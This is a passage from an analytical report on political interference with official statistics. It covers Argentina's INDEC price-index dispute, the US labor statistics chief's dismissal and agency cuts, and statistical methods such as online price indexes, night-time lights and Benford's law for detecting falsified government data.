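Caputo made his remark about January on 2 February, eight days before INDEC published any inflation figure for that month. If he was describing INDEC's own calculations, he had early access to the results under both methods and was deciding which method INDEC would use.

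### What the weights change

The new index gives more weight to services and less to food. According to *El maquillaje del IPC* (2026), a hostile article in the local outlet Primera Página, housing, water, electricity and other fuels rise from 9.4 to 14.5 percent of the basket, transport rises from 11 to 14.3 percent, and food falls from 26.9 to 22.7 percent.

This matters because Milei's government has been cutting subsidies for electricity and gas, which raises what households pay. Suppose that in one month housing and utilities rise by 6 percent and everything else by 2 percent. The two sets of weights give:

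Old weights: 0.094 × 6 + 0.906 × 2 = 2.38 percent

New weights: 0.145 × 6 + 0.855 × 2 = 2.58 percent

The difference is 0.2 percentage points in one month, and over a year of such months it would grow to more than 3 points. Both lines use the same prices. If housing and utility prices rose as fast as everything else, the two indices would match, and if they rose more slowly, the new index would be lower.

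Caputo and his critics could therefore both be right. The new index may have read lower in December and January because utility bills rose slowly in those months, or because of another change in the basket. The critics were mainly concerned about the months that followed. Camilo Tiscornia, a consultant and former central bank official whom Debre interviewed, expected large increases in regulated prices during 2026 and said the new method would give them much more weight. *In Argentina, inflation data dispute kindles fears of political meddling* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Financial Express, quotes an opposition congresswoman, Julia Strada, calling the delay "a trick".

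The prediction about regulated prices was correct. They rose by 35.2 percent in the first ten months of 2026, according to El Litoral's *Tras tocar un piso en agosto, los precios volvieron a acelerarse* (2026). Core inflation, which excludes regulated and seasonal prices, was 23.6 percent. In October alone, housing and utilities rose by 4.2 percent, and El Destape's *La inflación se aceleró en octubre y arrojó un 2,2%* (2026) attributes much of this to the government's decisions on gas tariffs and subsidies.

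Two private consultancies, LCG and Equilibra, have estimated what inflation would have been with the 2017/18 weights. The July figures below come from Primera Página and the October ones from Río Negro's *El nuevo IPC habría elevado más la inflación de octubre 2026* (2026).

| Consultancy | Period in 2026 | Official inflation, percent | Estimate with 2017/18 weights, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCG | July | 2.1 | 2.5 |
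| Equilibra | July | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| LCG | January to July | 19.3 | 21.3 |
| Equilibra | January to July | 19.3 | 20.5 |
| Equilibra | October | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Equilibra | January to October | 26.3 | 28.1 |

The two firms disagree about July, so a single month is weak evidence. Over longer periods, both find that the old weights make inflation look lower. Neither can reproduce the shelved index exactly, because INDEC had also planned to change its samples, price collection methods and geographic coverage.

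The gap sounds larger in estimates that cover several years. El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado* reports a calculation by another consultancy, Qualy, which put inflation since December 2023 at 344.3 percent with the new method, 15.5 points above the official figure. Because prices had more than quadrupled by either measure, that difference means the price level was less than 4 percent higher than the official index showed.

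Even the shelved index would have been out of date when it was released. Núñez (2026), in *Inflación*, reports an estimate of annual inflation using spending weights updated to 2026. It is 36.2 percent, compared with the official 33.4 percent.

These gaps are far smaller than those of the Kirchner years, when critics accused the government of reporting only a fraction of actual inflation. The official figure has also repeatedly embarrassed the present government. January's inflation was 2.9 percent, above most private forecasts. Sergio Berensztein, a political consultant in Buenos Aires, told Debre that a figure of 1.2 or 2 percent would not have been credible after the resignation, but that nobody could really say 2.9 percent was manipulated.

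His point shows how much the decision had damaged trust. INDEC was believable that month partly because its news was bad, and a low figure would have looked suspicious even if it had been accurate.

### A promised law and a presidential complaint

In July 2026 Santiago Santurio, a deputy from Milei's party, proposed a law to protect INDEC from manipulation. Milei welcomed the proposal, but his spokesman, Adrián Ravier, called it only "an idea" that the government still had to evaluate, according to La Prensa's *El Gobierno evalúa “blindar” por ley el INDEC para evitar manipulaciones*. A serious version would have to take decisions about methods and release dates away from the economy minister, a change that would have prevented Caputo's decision in February.

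The law would also have to address funding, because a government can interfere with statistics by withdrawing money, without telling statisticians what to write. The Buenos Aires Herald reports that the tourism secretariat stopped paying INDEC to produce international tourism statistics after they became contentious within the government. The figures showed how much Argentina was losing as its residents took holidays abroad.

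In September Milei criticised INDEC's figures himself. Seasonally adjusted economic activity, which excludes the effects of regular patterns such as harvests and holidays, had fallen by 2.9 percent between June and July. In a television interview he said the weights behind the seasonally adjusted figures were producing "cualquier cosa", roughly "any old thing", because the structure of the economy was changing so much. He also dismissed a rise in poverty to 32.3 percent in the first half of the year as an old snapshot.

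He had a technical point, because seasonal adjustment relies on past patterns and becomes less reliable when they change. Diario Huarpe's *El Gobierno nacional descartó cambios en la metodología del Indec* reports that he preferred the trend-cycle, a smoother series that filters out short-term movements. INDEC warned against reading too much into one month and noted that a similar fall of 2.6 percent in March 2025 had largely reversed in April. But his argument about outdated weights applies at least as well to a price index that uses household spending from 2004/05, and he did not ask INDEC to update it.

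The government said it planned no changes at the institute. Raúl Llaneza, a union leader at INDEC, told La Nación that a president who discredits official statistics damages trust in them. He also found it contradictory to promise INDEC legal protection while blocking the index it had announced. He listed control over its own budget, job security and decent pay among the requirements for independence, none of which a rule about methods would provide.

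On 24 November the cabinet chief, Diego Santilli, answered Senate questions about the index. He called the existing version "robust" and said it followed international standards and the UN's Fundamental Principles, according to Novedades del Sur's *Santilli defiende metodología del INDEC para medir inflación*. He gave no date for a new version. He also said the economy ministry continually evaluates and tests improvements to the method, although under the UN principles statistical agencies make such choices on professional grounds.

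José Mayans, who leads the Peronist senators, had asked to see INDEC's internal documents. Santilli replied that the agency's technical reports and memoranda are not public, because they inform decisions about methods. Statistical offices have good reasons to keep drafts private, since staff may otherwise avoid putting doubts in writing. But INDEC had finished this index and set a publication date. Without the index's results for December and January, nobody outside the government can check Caputo's claim that they were slightly lower.

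## The United States after the dismissal of the labor statistics chief

On 1 August 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), on the day it published a weak employment report. The BLS, part of the US Labor Department, measures employment, wages and prices. In Argentina, false prices entered the consumer price index within months of the dismissal of the official who ran it. Nobody has shown that anything similar happened in the United States.

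### The accusation

The BLS reported slow job growth in July and lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump wrote on social media that the numbers "were RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad". He also accused McEntarfer, whom President Joe Biden had appointed, of faking job figures before the 2024 election to help the Democratic candidate, Kamala Harris. He cited two earlier corrections, writing that the BLS had overstated job growth by about 818,000 in March 2024 and by 112,000 in August and September.

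The corrections were real, but their timing counts against the accusation. The BLS announced the first in August 2024 and the second on 1 November, four days before the election. An agency trying to help Harris would have had good reason to delay both until after the vote.

Gurley and Ackerman describe the 818,000 correction as routine in *Trump taps career staffer to lead statistics agency whose chief he fired*. Each month the BLS surveys a sample of employers and publishes an estimate before all of them have replied. It revises that estimate over the next two months as more replies arrive and as it recalculates the seasonal adjustment. The 818,000 correction came from a separate annual check, in which the BLS compares the survey with unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly all employers but take months to compile.

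Monthly job growth is a small difference between two large numbers. About 158 million people were on US payrolls in August 2025, so a revision of 258,000 changes the total by less than 0.2 percent. *US jobs report* (2026), an opinion column in Mint, puts the 90 percent confidence interval for the monthly change at around 122,000 jobs and notes that about half of the reports in 2026 showed changes too small to distinguish from zero.

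Someone looking for signs of manipulation could point to either revision of the September 2026 jobs figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first estimated growth of 29,000 jobs and then raised it to 60,000, according to IndustryWeek's *October Jobs Report* (2026). A month later it cut the figure to 3,000, according to the BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026).

### The case against the agency's accuracy

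E.J. Antoni, the conservative economist whom Trump first chose to replace McEntarfer, makes a more serious complaint. In *The tale of the disappearing jobs numbers* (Antoni, 2026), he points out that the BLS cut its estimate of job growth in the year to March 2025 by almost 900,000, and that revisions erased about half of the job growth initially reported for Biden's last year in office.

Errors this large, in the same direction two years running, are unlikely to be bad luck alone. By Antoni's account, the BLS has since cut its estimate of employment at the end of 2025 by almost 1.1 million, which leaves almost no job growth in that year, so the early estimates made the job market look better than it was under Trump as well as Biden. A fault in the method therefore seems more likely than a political motive, though one-sided errors can also be a sign of convenient guessing, as in Greece. The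 fault may lie in the allowance the BLS makes for firms that have just opened or closed, which its survey cannot easily capture.

The White House has also shifted toward criticizing the data's accuracy. In May 2026 spokesperson Taylor Rogers told Straight Arrow that the BLS had failed the country for years through "notoriously unreliable data, massive revisions and lack of leadership" (*Trump claimed economic data is 'rigged.'*). That would be a fair reason to review the agency's methods, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss McEntarfer, because Antoni dates the problems to the spring of 2022 and she became commissioner in 2024. The administration had also disbanded the outside boards that advised the BLS on collecting and analysing data.

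Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) write in *The Value of Reliable Statistics* that the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation or incompetence. Erica Groshen led the BLS under President Barack Obama, so she is not a neutral judge of the agency. But Kathy Utgoff, a commissioner appointed by President George W. Bush, told Straight Arrow that nobody had ever rigged the data, and Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, said he saw no manipulation so far.

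The figures are better evidence than these assurances. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, notes that since the dismissal the BLS has reported job losses in some months and a jump in inflation, neither of which the president would have wanted.

### Why the head of the agency matters

Career staff calculate the employment figure, not the commissioner, who is the only political appointee among roughly 2,000 employees, according to Smith, in *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency*. As in Argentina, anyone who wanted to falsify the figure would probably need many people to cooperate.

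The public can't inspect employers' survey responses, which are confidential. People who use the figures have to trust that the head of the agency would refuse an improper request and protect staff who did the same. If a president dismisses the head over an unwelcome number, users have less reason to trust that the next head would do so.

An invented example shows how this makes good news less believable. Suppose an honest agency reports good news in half of all months, while a compromised agency reports it every month. Someone who thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the agency is compromised should raise that to about 4 percent after one good report, and someone who starts at 20 percent should raise it to about 33 percent. The second person learns less about the economy from the same report, even if every figure in it is correct. A bad report would prove the agency honest in this example,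 which is roughly why the job losses reported since the dismissal have helped the BLS's reputation.

### The cost of lost trust

Bloom and colleagues tried to estimate what the dismissal cost the economy. They used the daily Economic Policy Uncertainty index, which measures the share of newspaper articles containing terms related to uncertainty about economic policy. The index averaged 251.2 in the week before the dismissal and 378.0 in the week that began with it, a rise of 126.8 points, or about 50 percent. Only four of 482 employment reports since 1985 came with a larger rise.

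Some of that rise had other causes. Large employment revisions might create uncertainty on their own, so the researchers estimated their usual effect from earlier reports and subtracted it, which left 118.4 points. On the afternoon of the dismissal, Federal Reserve governor Adriana Kugler also announced her resignation. Trump had ordered new tariff rates for dozens of countries on 31 July, which took effect on 7 August, so almost all the tariff news fell in the second week.

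To separate the effect of the dismissal from that of other events, Bloom and colleagues searched Google News for articles from that week. They found 253 that mentioned uncertainty, of which 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or the BLS. They therefore attributed 18.6 percent of the remaining rise, or 22 points, to the dismissal.

An earlier study by Bloom and two other economists had linked a 90-point rise in the index lasting a month to a 1.1 percent fall in industrial production. The new paper applies that percentage to the whole of GDP, which was running at $31,098 billion a year, and scales it down for a rise of 22 points lasting one week:

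(22 ÷ 90) × 1.1 percent × (12 ÷ 52) × $31,098 billion ≈ $19.3 billion

The BLS had a budget of $704 million that year. The paper rounds the comparison to a benefit of about $25 for every dollar spent on the agency, though the exact ratio is closer to 27. The result depends heavily on how much of the rise in the index one attributes to the dismissal:

| Share of the rise attributed to the dismissal | Rise in index, points | Lost output, $ billion | Lost output per dollar of BLS budget |
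|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, after adjusting for the revisions | 118.4 | 103.9 | $148 |
| McEntarfer's share of articles naming her or Kugler | 83.4 | 73.2 | $104 |
| Share of "uncertainty" articles naming her or the BLS | 22.0 | 19.3 | $27 |

Bloom and colleagues sensibly prefer the bottom row, but even that may attribute too much to the dismissal. An article about the weak jobs report would probably name the BLS and might well mention uncertainty, so it would count toward the 18.6 percent even if it treated the dismissal as a side issue. The adjustment for revisions doesn't solve this, because it accounts for the size of the revisions but not the weakness of July's job growth.

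The index also measures what newspapers print, which is only a proxy for how uncertain businesses feel. A president who dismisses a senior official and calls the figures rigged will get heavy news coverage even if no company postpones an investment. The researchers reply that uncertainty often outlasts the coverage, so a short rise in the index can indicate a longer rise in uncertainty. That is plausible, but a comparison of two weeks can't test it.

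The conversion into dollars is less cautious than the choice of 18.6 percent. Industrial production covers mainly factories, mines and utilities, and usually swings more than the economy as a whole. Using the earlier study's 0.35 percent fall in employment instead would reduce the loss to about $6 billion. The calculation also multiplies by a full year of GDP, so it assumes output stays lower for a year after one week of uncertainty. If the effect lasted three months, the $19.3 billion would fall to less than $5 billion, or about $7 per dollar of budget. Losses could be lasting, according to the paper, because a company that drops a research or training project may never return to it.

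The estimate implies about 31,000 lost jobs, far too few to detect in a payroll survey with a margin of error of 122,000, so nobody can check it against what happened afterwards.

The paper arrives at $25 by estimating the cost of a marginal loss of trust, meaning a small reduction from a high level, and dividing it by the BLS's entire budget. The figure is therefore not the return on giving the agency another dollar. The dismissal cost the BLS no money, and a larger budget would not have prevented it. Bloom and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, because people kept using the data and the figures have many benefits besides reducing uncertainty. They are probably right that trustworthy statistics are worth far more than they cost, but the study is weaker evidence for this than its precise ratio suggests.

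### Staff cuts and missing data

The federal statistical agencies were also losing many of the people who produce their figures. Bowen, Citro and colleagues (2025) found in *The Nation's Data at Risk*, a report for the American Statistical Association, that most of the 13 main agencies had lost 20 to 30 percent of their staff. With better data, Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026) found in the association's next report, *2026 Midyear Update*, that the 11 agencies they could count had lost between 14 and 88 percent. The BLS shrank from 2,321 employees to 1,846. The National Center for Education Statistics went from about 100 to 12, after the government dismissed all but three of its staff in March 2025.

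Only six of the 13 agencies had a permanent head in July 2026. More than a third of senior posts at the BLS were vacant at the start of that year. Seven agencies had begun hiring again, though Mutikani reports that most of the jobs the BLS advertised were entry-level.

The administration presented its job cuts as a way to shrink the government, and they went well beyond statistics. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data* counts more than 264,000 federal positions cut in 18 months. The center, which opposes much of the administration's social policy, argues that losing researchers may hide the harm from cuts to food assistance and health coverage. The job cuts may have that effect, but cuts this broad are weak evidence that anyone intended to hide the harm.

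The BLS had money problems long before Trump's second term. Its funding has fallen by well over 20 percent since 2010 after inflation, according to Mint. The share of approached households that take part in the survey behind the unemployment rate has also fallen, from almost nine in ten a decade ago to fewer than seven in ten now, according to Hindustan Times' *Bad government statistics can cost the economy billions*. McEntarfer has said that response rates are falling everywhere, but that budget cuts make it harder to pay for the extra work of reaching people. This could become a cycle in which lower funding leads to larger revisions, which politicians then cite as evidence that the agency is dishonest.

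In 2025 the BLS reduced the number of prices it collects for the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown that autumn also prevented it from collecting the data for October's unemployment rate, which left the first gap in the agency's history.

Other data disappeared or came out late. FedScoop's *Meet the former U.S. data chief taking the 'Lorax' approach* reports that dozens of federal datasets have vanished and that officials have removed or altered hundreds of categories in others, often without announcing it.

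The clearest case of suspected political timing involves tax statistics. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was due to publish figures in July 2026 that would have given an early indication of how many people were using new tax breaks on tips and overtime, one of the governing party's most popular policies. It postponed them to September, then indefinitely, and they were still unpublished in October, shortly before the midterm elections. Talking Points Memo's *Data That Would Measure the Effectiveness of Key Trump, GOP Policies* cites a report that the IRS was waiting for approval from the Treasury, its parent department. Barry Johnson, who used to run the IRS statistics division, says the law gives the Treasury no role in deciding when to publish. Neither the IRS nor the Treasury answered the outlet's questions. If the report is right, officials kept the figures from voters without having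 to alter them.

### The Commerce Department's integrity policy

The Commerce Department includes the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates GDP. In January 2025, days before Trump returned to office, the department adopted a scientific integrity policy that banned officials from interfering in data collection or analysis without scientific justification. The policy also aimed to ensure that findings "are not suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes".

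NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* says the department removed this language on 19 August 2026 without announcing it. The revised policy also no longer lists protection from inappropriate influence among the hallmarks of scientific integrity. The department did not respond to NPR, so there is no public explanation to compare with the critics' view.

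A day earlier, the Census Bureau had published a report with claims about voting by non-citizens. The report named no author, and NPR linked the team behind it to a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. Robert Santos, who led the bureau under Biden, called the report's publication an example of inappropriate influence. He thinks the department may have changed the policy to match what it was already doing. If he is right, the old wording did not prevent the report even while in force.

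The Trust Regulation still forbids such interference, but Nancy Potok, a former deputy director of the Census Bureau, calls the change a major one that removes guardrails. The change could eventually affect the BLS as well, because the administration has proposed moving the agency from the Labor Department to Commerce.

The department had already overruled its statisticians on a question of method. In June 2026 it banned differential privacy, a group of techniques that add controlled random errors to published tables to prevent anyone from identifying individuals. The method was open to debate, since some researchers had long complained that the errors make figures for small places less accurate, but the department imposed the answer, much as Argentina's economy minister did with the price index. The ban delayed the American Community Survey, the main source of detailed local data. Its first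 results for 2025 came out six weeks late, and Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* reported that the next batch, normally published in December, had no release date. The bureau must still protect people's privacy, so it may also have to publish less about small areas.

A separate change could make statisticians easier to dismiss. The administration is moving an estimated 50,000 federal employees who influence policy into a category with fewer job protections, which the White House says will make them more accountable. Pierson and colleagues report that the administration has already applied the category to statisticians in the White House budget office. Groshen fears the category will be extended to the statistical agencies, whose staff produce figures that affect policy but don't make policy.

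### A new commissioner

Trump withdrew Antoni's nomination after some Republican senators opposed it. In January 2026 he announced that he would nominate Brett Matsumoto, an expert on measuring prices. Matsumoto had worked at the BLS since 2015 and was on leave to work at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. William Beach, who led the BLS in Trump's first term, said he was relieved, and Groshen said she was much less worried than she had been about Antoni.

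The Senate confirmed Matsumoto on 7 August 2026 by 51 votes to 47. The vote also covered dozens of other nominees, so the narrow margin is weak evidence of what senators thought of him. He had promised senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that the BLS would announce changes in advance and publish the research behind them. These commitments are close to what European law requires, but they depend on his personal promise.

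Hours before the vote, the BLS published its largest downward revisions since those before McEntarfer's dismissal, but Matsumoto still took the job. In December, the agency reported that employment had fallen by 6,000 in November. It also lowered its September and October figures by a combined 78,000.

Public trust had already slipped by the time Matsumoto was nominated. Bowen and colleagues report that 57 percent of American adults tended to trust federal statistics in June 2025, 55 percent in August and 52 percent in September. The dismissal may have caused the decline, but small changes between polls can arise by chance, and the staff cuts were also in the news. The poll also doesn't distinguish people who believed Trump's claim that the figures were rigged from people who feared he would start rigging them.

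So far, there is evidence of lost trust and capacity, but no evidence that any figure has been falsified. Groshen says former officials and experienced users are watching the data closely and know what manipulation would look like. They rely partly on contacts inside the BLS, which has lost many of its most experienced people.

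## Statistical tests and field experiments on independent measurement

Outsiders who distrust a published figure can measure the same thing themselves. If that is too hard, they can search the published data for patterns that honest measurement would be unlikely to produce. Economists have done both, and in one Indian state they also ran an experiment on the measurers.

### A price index from supermarket websites

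After the Argentine government took over its consumer price index in 2007, private economists began publishing their own estimates of inflation. The government dismissed these because they relied on small and unrepresentative samples. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, answered the objection with a very large sample. From October 2007 to March 2011, software at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recorded the price of every product on the website of Argentina's largest supermarket chain each day. It did the same for one supermarket each in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. Each retailer listed about 21,000 products on average, and Argentina's milk category alone had 781 brands and package sizes.

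For each product, Cavallo divided the day's price by the previous day's. He then took the geometric mean of these ratios within each category, which for n products is:

R = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

If the price of one of two cartons of milk rises by 10 percent and the other stays the same, R is the square root of 1.10, an increase of about 4.9 percent. Multiplying the daily values of R together gives an index for the category. Cavallo averaged the category indexes using the weights from each country's official index, except in Venezuela, where the data had no usable categories, so he averaged all the products directly.

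He compared the result with the parts of the official index that cover food, drink and household goods. Milk or soap therefore had the same weight in both indices, and any gap between them had to come from the prices or how each side handled them.

In Chile, prices rose by an average of 3.00 percent a year online and 3.19 percent in the official figures. In Venezuela the rates were 27.43 and 29.38 percent, and in Brazil and Colombia the two averages were also nearly identical. In Argentina the average was 20.14 percent online and 8.38 percent in the official figures. Over three and a half years, the Argentine online index more than doubled, while the official index rose by 35 percent.

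The results from the other four countries make it hard to attribute the gap between Argentina's online and official inflation to the method. A single supermarket's prices can still be unrepresentative of a whole country's, and in Brazil, where the retailer had 15 percent of the market, the online index often rose in different months from the official one. But an unrepresentative retailer should first cause a mismatch in timing, and the timing matched better in Argentina than in any of the other countries. Inflation rose and fell at the same times in both Argentine indices, and only its level differed.

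Cavallo also tested several innocent explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The chain was unusual | Used a small online-only shop with richer customers | Inflation was still far above the official rate |
| INDEC priced goods under price controls | Used only the 597 products that had been under controls at some point | Prices jumped when controls ended, and average inflation was similar to the other online indices |
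| The calculation differed from INDEC's | Copied INDEC's published basket of basic foods | The basket rose by 91 percent online and 31 percent officially |

Another clue comes from the price of the food basket in March 2008, when farmers protesting against an export tax blocked roads and basic foods became scarce. The online price jumped and later returned to its earlier trend, while the official price hardly moved.

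Cavallo came closest to reproducing the official index when he took a third of each day's online inflation. He inferred that someone was probably changing the total at the end of the calculation, since changing thousands of individual prices would involve many more people. This fits poorly with Aragão and Linsi's account, in which INDEC's new managers removed large price rises and substituted agreed prices. A parallel measure can show the size of an error without showing how it arose.

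The false prices also distorted poverty statistics. INDEC counted people as extremely poor if they could not afford the basic food basket, so understating the basket's price also understated extreme poverty. Official statistics put extreme poverty at 2.5 percent in early 2011. Using the online prices and INDEC's own income survey, Cavallo estimated it at 6.69 percent. He estimated poverty under the broader definition at 25.9 percent, compared with the official 9.9 percent.

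Some of the evidence came from the government's own figures. The GDP deflator, a broader price measure that statisticians use to remove inflation from GDP, moved closely with the consumer price index from 1994 to 2006 but rose considerably faster from 2007. Cavallo argues that if the deflator had risen as slowly as the consumer index, it would have implied real growth of more than 10 percent for several years, which nobody would have believed. Few voters or journalists follow the deflator, so a more realistic one did the government little harm.

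Price indices published by provincial governments also disagreed with INDEC's. But provinces rely on tax money from the federal government, and by the time Cavallo's paper appeared, seven of them had announced that they would stop publishing. Cavallo's data collection needed only an internet connection, so the federal government could not interfere with it in the same way. A province with its own statisticians is a weaker check than a website if the government under scrutiny controls the province's budget. According to Inflación Verdadera (2017), the website where Cavallo published his estimates, the work grew into a larger research project at MIT and then a private company, PriceStats.

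### Night-time lights and economic growth

Most official figures are harder to remeasure than the price of milk. Nobody outside the government can recalculate a country's GDP from scratch, for example, so researchers compare the reported figure with a related measure that the government can't easily falsify.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used the light that satellites record at night. Places usually become brighter as their economies grow. If dictatorships exaggerate growth more than democracies do, the same increase in light should go with a larger increase in reported GDP. An earlier version of the study, Martinez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), sets out the test as an equation, in simplified form:

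ln(GDP) = b·ln(lights) + c·autocracy + d·ln(lights)·autocracy + country and year effects

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so b is roughly the percentage change in reported GDP that goes with a 1 percent change in light. The term d measures how much larger that response is in more autocratic countries. The term c allows GDP and lights to differ between regimes for other reasons, and the country effects remove permanent differences between countries, such as one being brighter than another.

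Autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, according to the published estimate, which uses data from 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, gives the example of a government that reports 2.7 percent growth when the true rate is 2 percent. The earlier version, with fewer countries and years, put the exaggeration in the most autocratic countries at 15 to 30 percent, so the result depends somewhat on the sample.

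A small exaggeration each year can change how countries compare over time. In the earlier version, four of the 20 fastest-growing countries between 1992 and 2008 were rated "free" by Freedom House, an American organization that scores political rights. After Martinez corrected the figures, nine of the 20 were.

An autocracy could also produce this pattern while reporting GDP honestly if its growth came from activities that add a lot to GDP but emit little light at night. Martinez checked for differences in industry, urbanization, access to electricity and the quality of statistical offices, and none of them removed the gap. Magee and Doces, in *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, had earlier found that dictatorships overstate growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year, but Martinez points out that their comparison could mistake a different pace of electrification for false reporting.

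Some of his additional results are harder than others to explain without falsification. The gap appears in investment and government spending, which statisticians calculate largely from government records. It doesn't appear in private consumption, exports or imports, which household surveys or trading partners can partly confirm. One would expect this pattern if governments falsify the parts that nobody else can check. But a dictatorship that really builds many dams and barracks would also report investment growth without producing much light. The gap is also larger in the year before an election, when governments may exaggerate growth or spend more.

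The evidence from foreign aid is stronger. The International Development Association, part of the World Bank, gives grants and low-interest loans to countries whose income per person is below a threshold, so a government below it has a reason to avoid reporting income above it. Among initially eligible countries, Martinez found that autocracies began to show excess growth only after their income had passed the threshold. It is difficult to see why the relationship between light and output should change at that point.

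None of this gives a reliable correction for any single country. Martinez concludes that China exaggerates its growth substantially. Clark and colleagues, whose work Aragão and Linsi review, also used night-time lights and found that China's national figures may understate growth. A test that works on average across many countries can still be wrong about one that uses light differently from the rest.

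### Suspicious digits

Invented numbers can look different from measured ones. In many naturally occurring collections of numbers, about 30 percent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9. This regularity is known as Benford's law, and it gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit d as:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Steady growth shows why small leading digits are common. An amount has to double to get from 100 to 200, but has to grow by only a ninth to get from 900 to 1,000, so it has a leading 1 for much longer than a leading 9.

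Harford (2011), in *Look out for No. 1*, gives the example of a manager who has to submit receipts for expenses above £20. If the manager invents many claims for £18 and £19, an accountant will find too many ones, eights and nines.

Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues (2011), in *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data*, used Benford's law to test figures relevant to the deficit limit that EU governments had reported to Eurostat. Among euro countries, Greece's data departed furthest from the law.

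The paper appeared after the Greek scandal, when people already knew which country should rank worst. With about 16 countries in the euro area, Greece would have had roughly a one in 16 chance of ranking worst even if the digits meant nothing. The result is therefore encouraging, but it would have been more impressive if it had been published as a warning in 2005.

Honest data can also fail the test. Benford's law works best for numbers that range widely in size, and a country whose GDP stays between 200 and 240 billion euros for ten years will report a leading 2 every time. Rounding or a change in accounting rules can distort the digits.

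Passing the test proves little either. Harford notes that Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, reported monthly returns that fitted Benford's law. A government can also understate its deficit without inventing any digits, by leaving out a hospital's debts. If officials multiplied every number in a table that fits the law by one third, the table would still fit, because the law does not depend on the unit of measurement.

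Aragão and Linsi cite a study by Michalski and Stoltz that found departures from Benford's law beyond Greece, in international payments data from countries under economic stress. Such countries have more reason to falsify their data, but a crisis may also change the underlying payments in unusual ways.

### Figures that stop at a convenient line

A test can also look for too many figures just on the favourable side of a threshold. Suppose a province has a growth target of 8 percent. If officials report honestly and can't control growth precisely, results just above 8 should be about as common as results just below it. If far more provinces report 8.1 than 7.9, somebody has probably adjusted either the figure or the economy to meet the target.

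Aragão and Linsi report that Lyu and colleagues used such a comparison to study Chinese growth targets and concluded that provincial figures overstate growth. But a governor whose province is slightly below its target in November may approve a road early, and growth then reaches the target without anyone falsifying a number. Approving the road early would be ordinary good management if the road were needed, but an example of what earlier sections called indirect means if it were useless.

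Kerner and colleagues found a similar pattern with foreign aid. Developing countries' reported income per person tended to be just below the World Bank's thresholds for aid, the main one of which was $885 in 2000. The pattern was clearest in countries that depend heavily on aid. These countries could be understating their income to keep the money. But losing aid may also slow a poor country's growth, which would keep some countries near the threshold even if all of them reported honestly.

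Researchers have tried several related tests, which Aragão and Linsi also review. The innocent explanations in this table are possibilities that each test has to rule out:

| Comparison | Finding | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in public debt against reported deficits | EU governments tend to report deficits that are too small | A government can borrow to buy assets, and exchange rates change the value of foreign debt |
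| First published debt figures against final ones | First figures in the EU tend to be too low, especially before unscheduled elections | Some bills and accounts arrive late |
| Reported growth against electricity use | Chinese provinces seem to overstate growth, most of all when their leaders change | Services need less electricity than factories |
| Number of missing figures | Autocracies leave more economic data unpublished | Some cannot afford to collect it |

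Aragão and Linsi judge most of the biases in this literature to be modest, but they think the studies together show convincingly that political interference occurs. Agreement between several imperfect tests is stronger evidence than any one of them, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. Economic trouble could make them all fail, since a crisis increases the temptation to manipulate figures and also disrupts debts, electricity use and record-keeping.

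### Whether independence makes figures more accurate

Finding false figures is easier than showing that independence prevents them. Governments decide how much independence to give their statisticians, and those that give more usually differ in other ways.

Martinez found that the night-lights gap was larger in countries without an elected legislature or executive. It was also larger where the central bank did not control monetary policy and where there was no national constitutional court. The gap was absent among countries that had joined the IMF's Special Data Dissemination Standard, which sets rules for the quality and availability of official statistics.

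These results fit the idea that checks on government protect statistics, but none of them measures the independence of a statistical office. A country with an independent central bank may also have a free press, opposition parties that study the figures and courts willing to prosecute officials, and this comparison cannot show which of them prevents officials from manipulating the growth figure. Countries join the IMF standard to borrow on international markets, so they already want lenders to trust their data.

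Boräng, Cornell and colleagues (2018), in *Cooking the books*, argue that politicized bureaucracies are part of the reason governments differ so much in the accurate knowledge they collect and publish. This is plausible, because an official who owes a job to a minister has more to lose by producing an unwelcome figure. But a poor country with weak institutions may have both political appointments and bad statistics without one causing the other.

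The bias in such comparisons could even hide a real benefit of independence. Governments often strengthen the law after a scandal, as Greece did in 2010, so a country with strong legal protections may have an unusually bad record. The bias could also exaggerate the benefit, because a government with nothing to hide loses little by granting independence, and its figures would have been accurate anyway.

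The comparisons between countries are therefore weak evidence that independence makes statistics more accurate. They make the claim more believable, but a government can't use them to estimate how much more accurate its statistics would become if it changed the law.

A change within one country is more informative, because much else stays the same. In Argentina, the consumer index and the GDP deflator moved together for 13 years, then diverged after the government took control of the index. Cavallo's online data begin only in October 2007, so only the deflator allows a comparison with the period before the takeover. The four other Latin American countries in his study, where online and official prices agreed, provide a further comparison. The main weakness is that the government took over the index because inflation had become a political problem in 2006. The case shows fairly clearly what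 losing independence did, but only in one country at a bad time.

Legal reforms adopted in many places at different times would make a better test. The EU's 2015 amendment can't serve as one because it applied to every member state, leaving no member under the old rules for comparison.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

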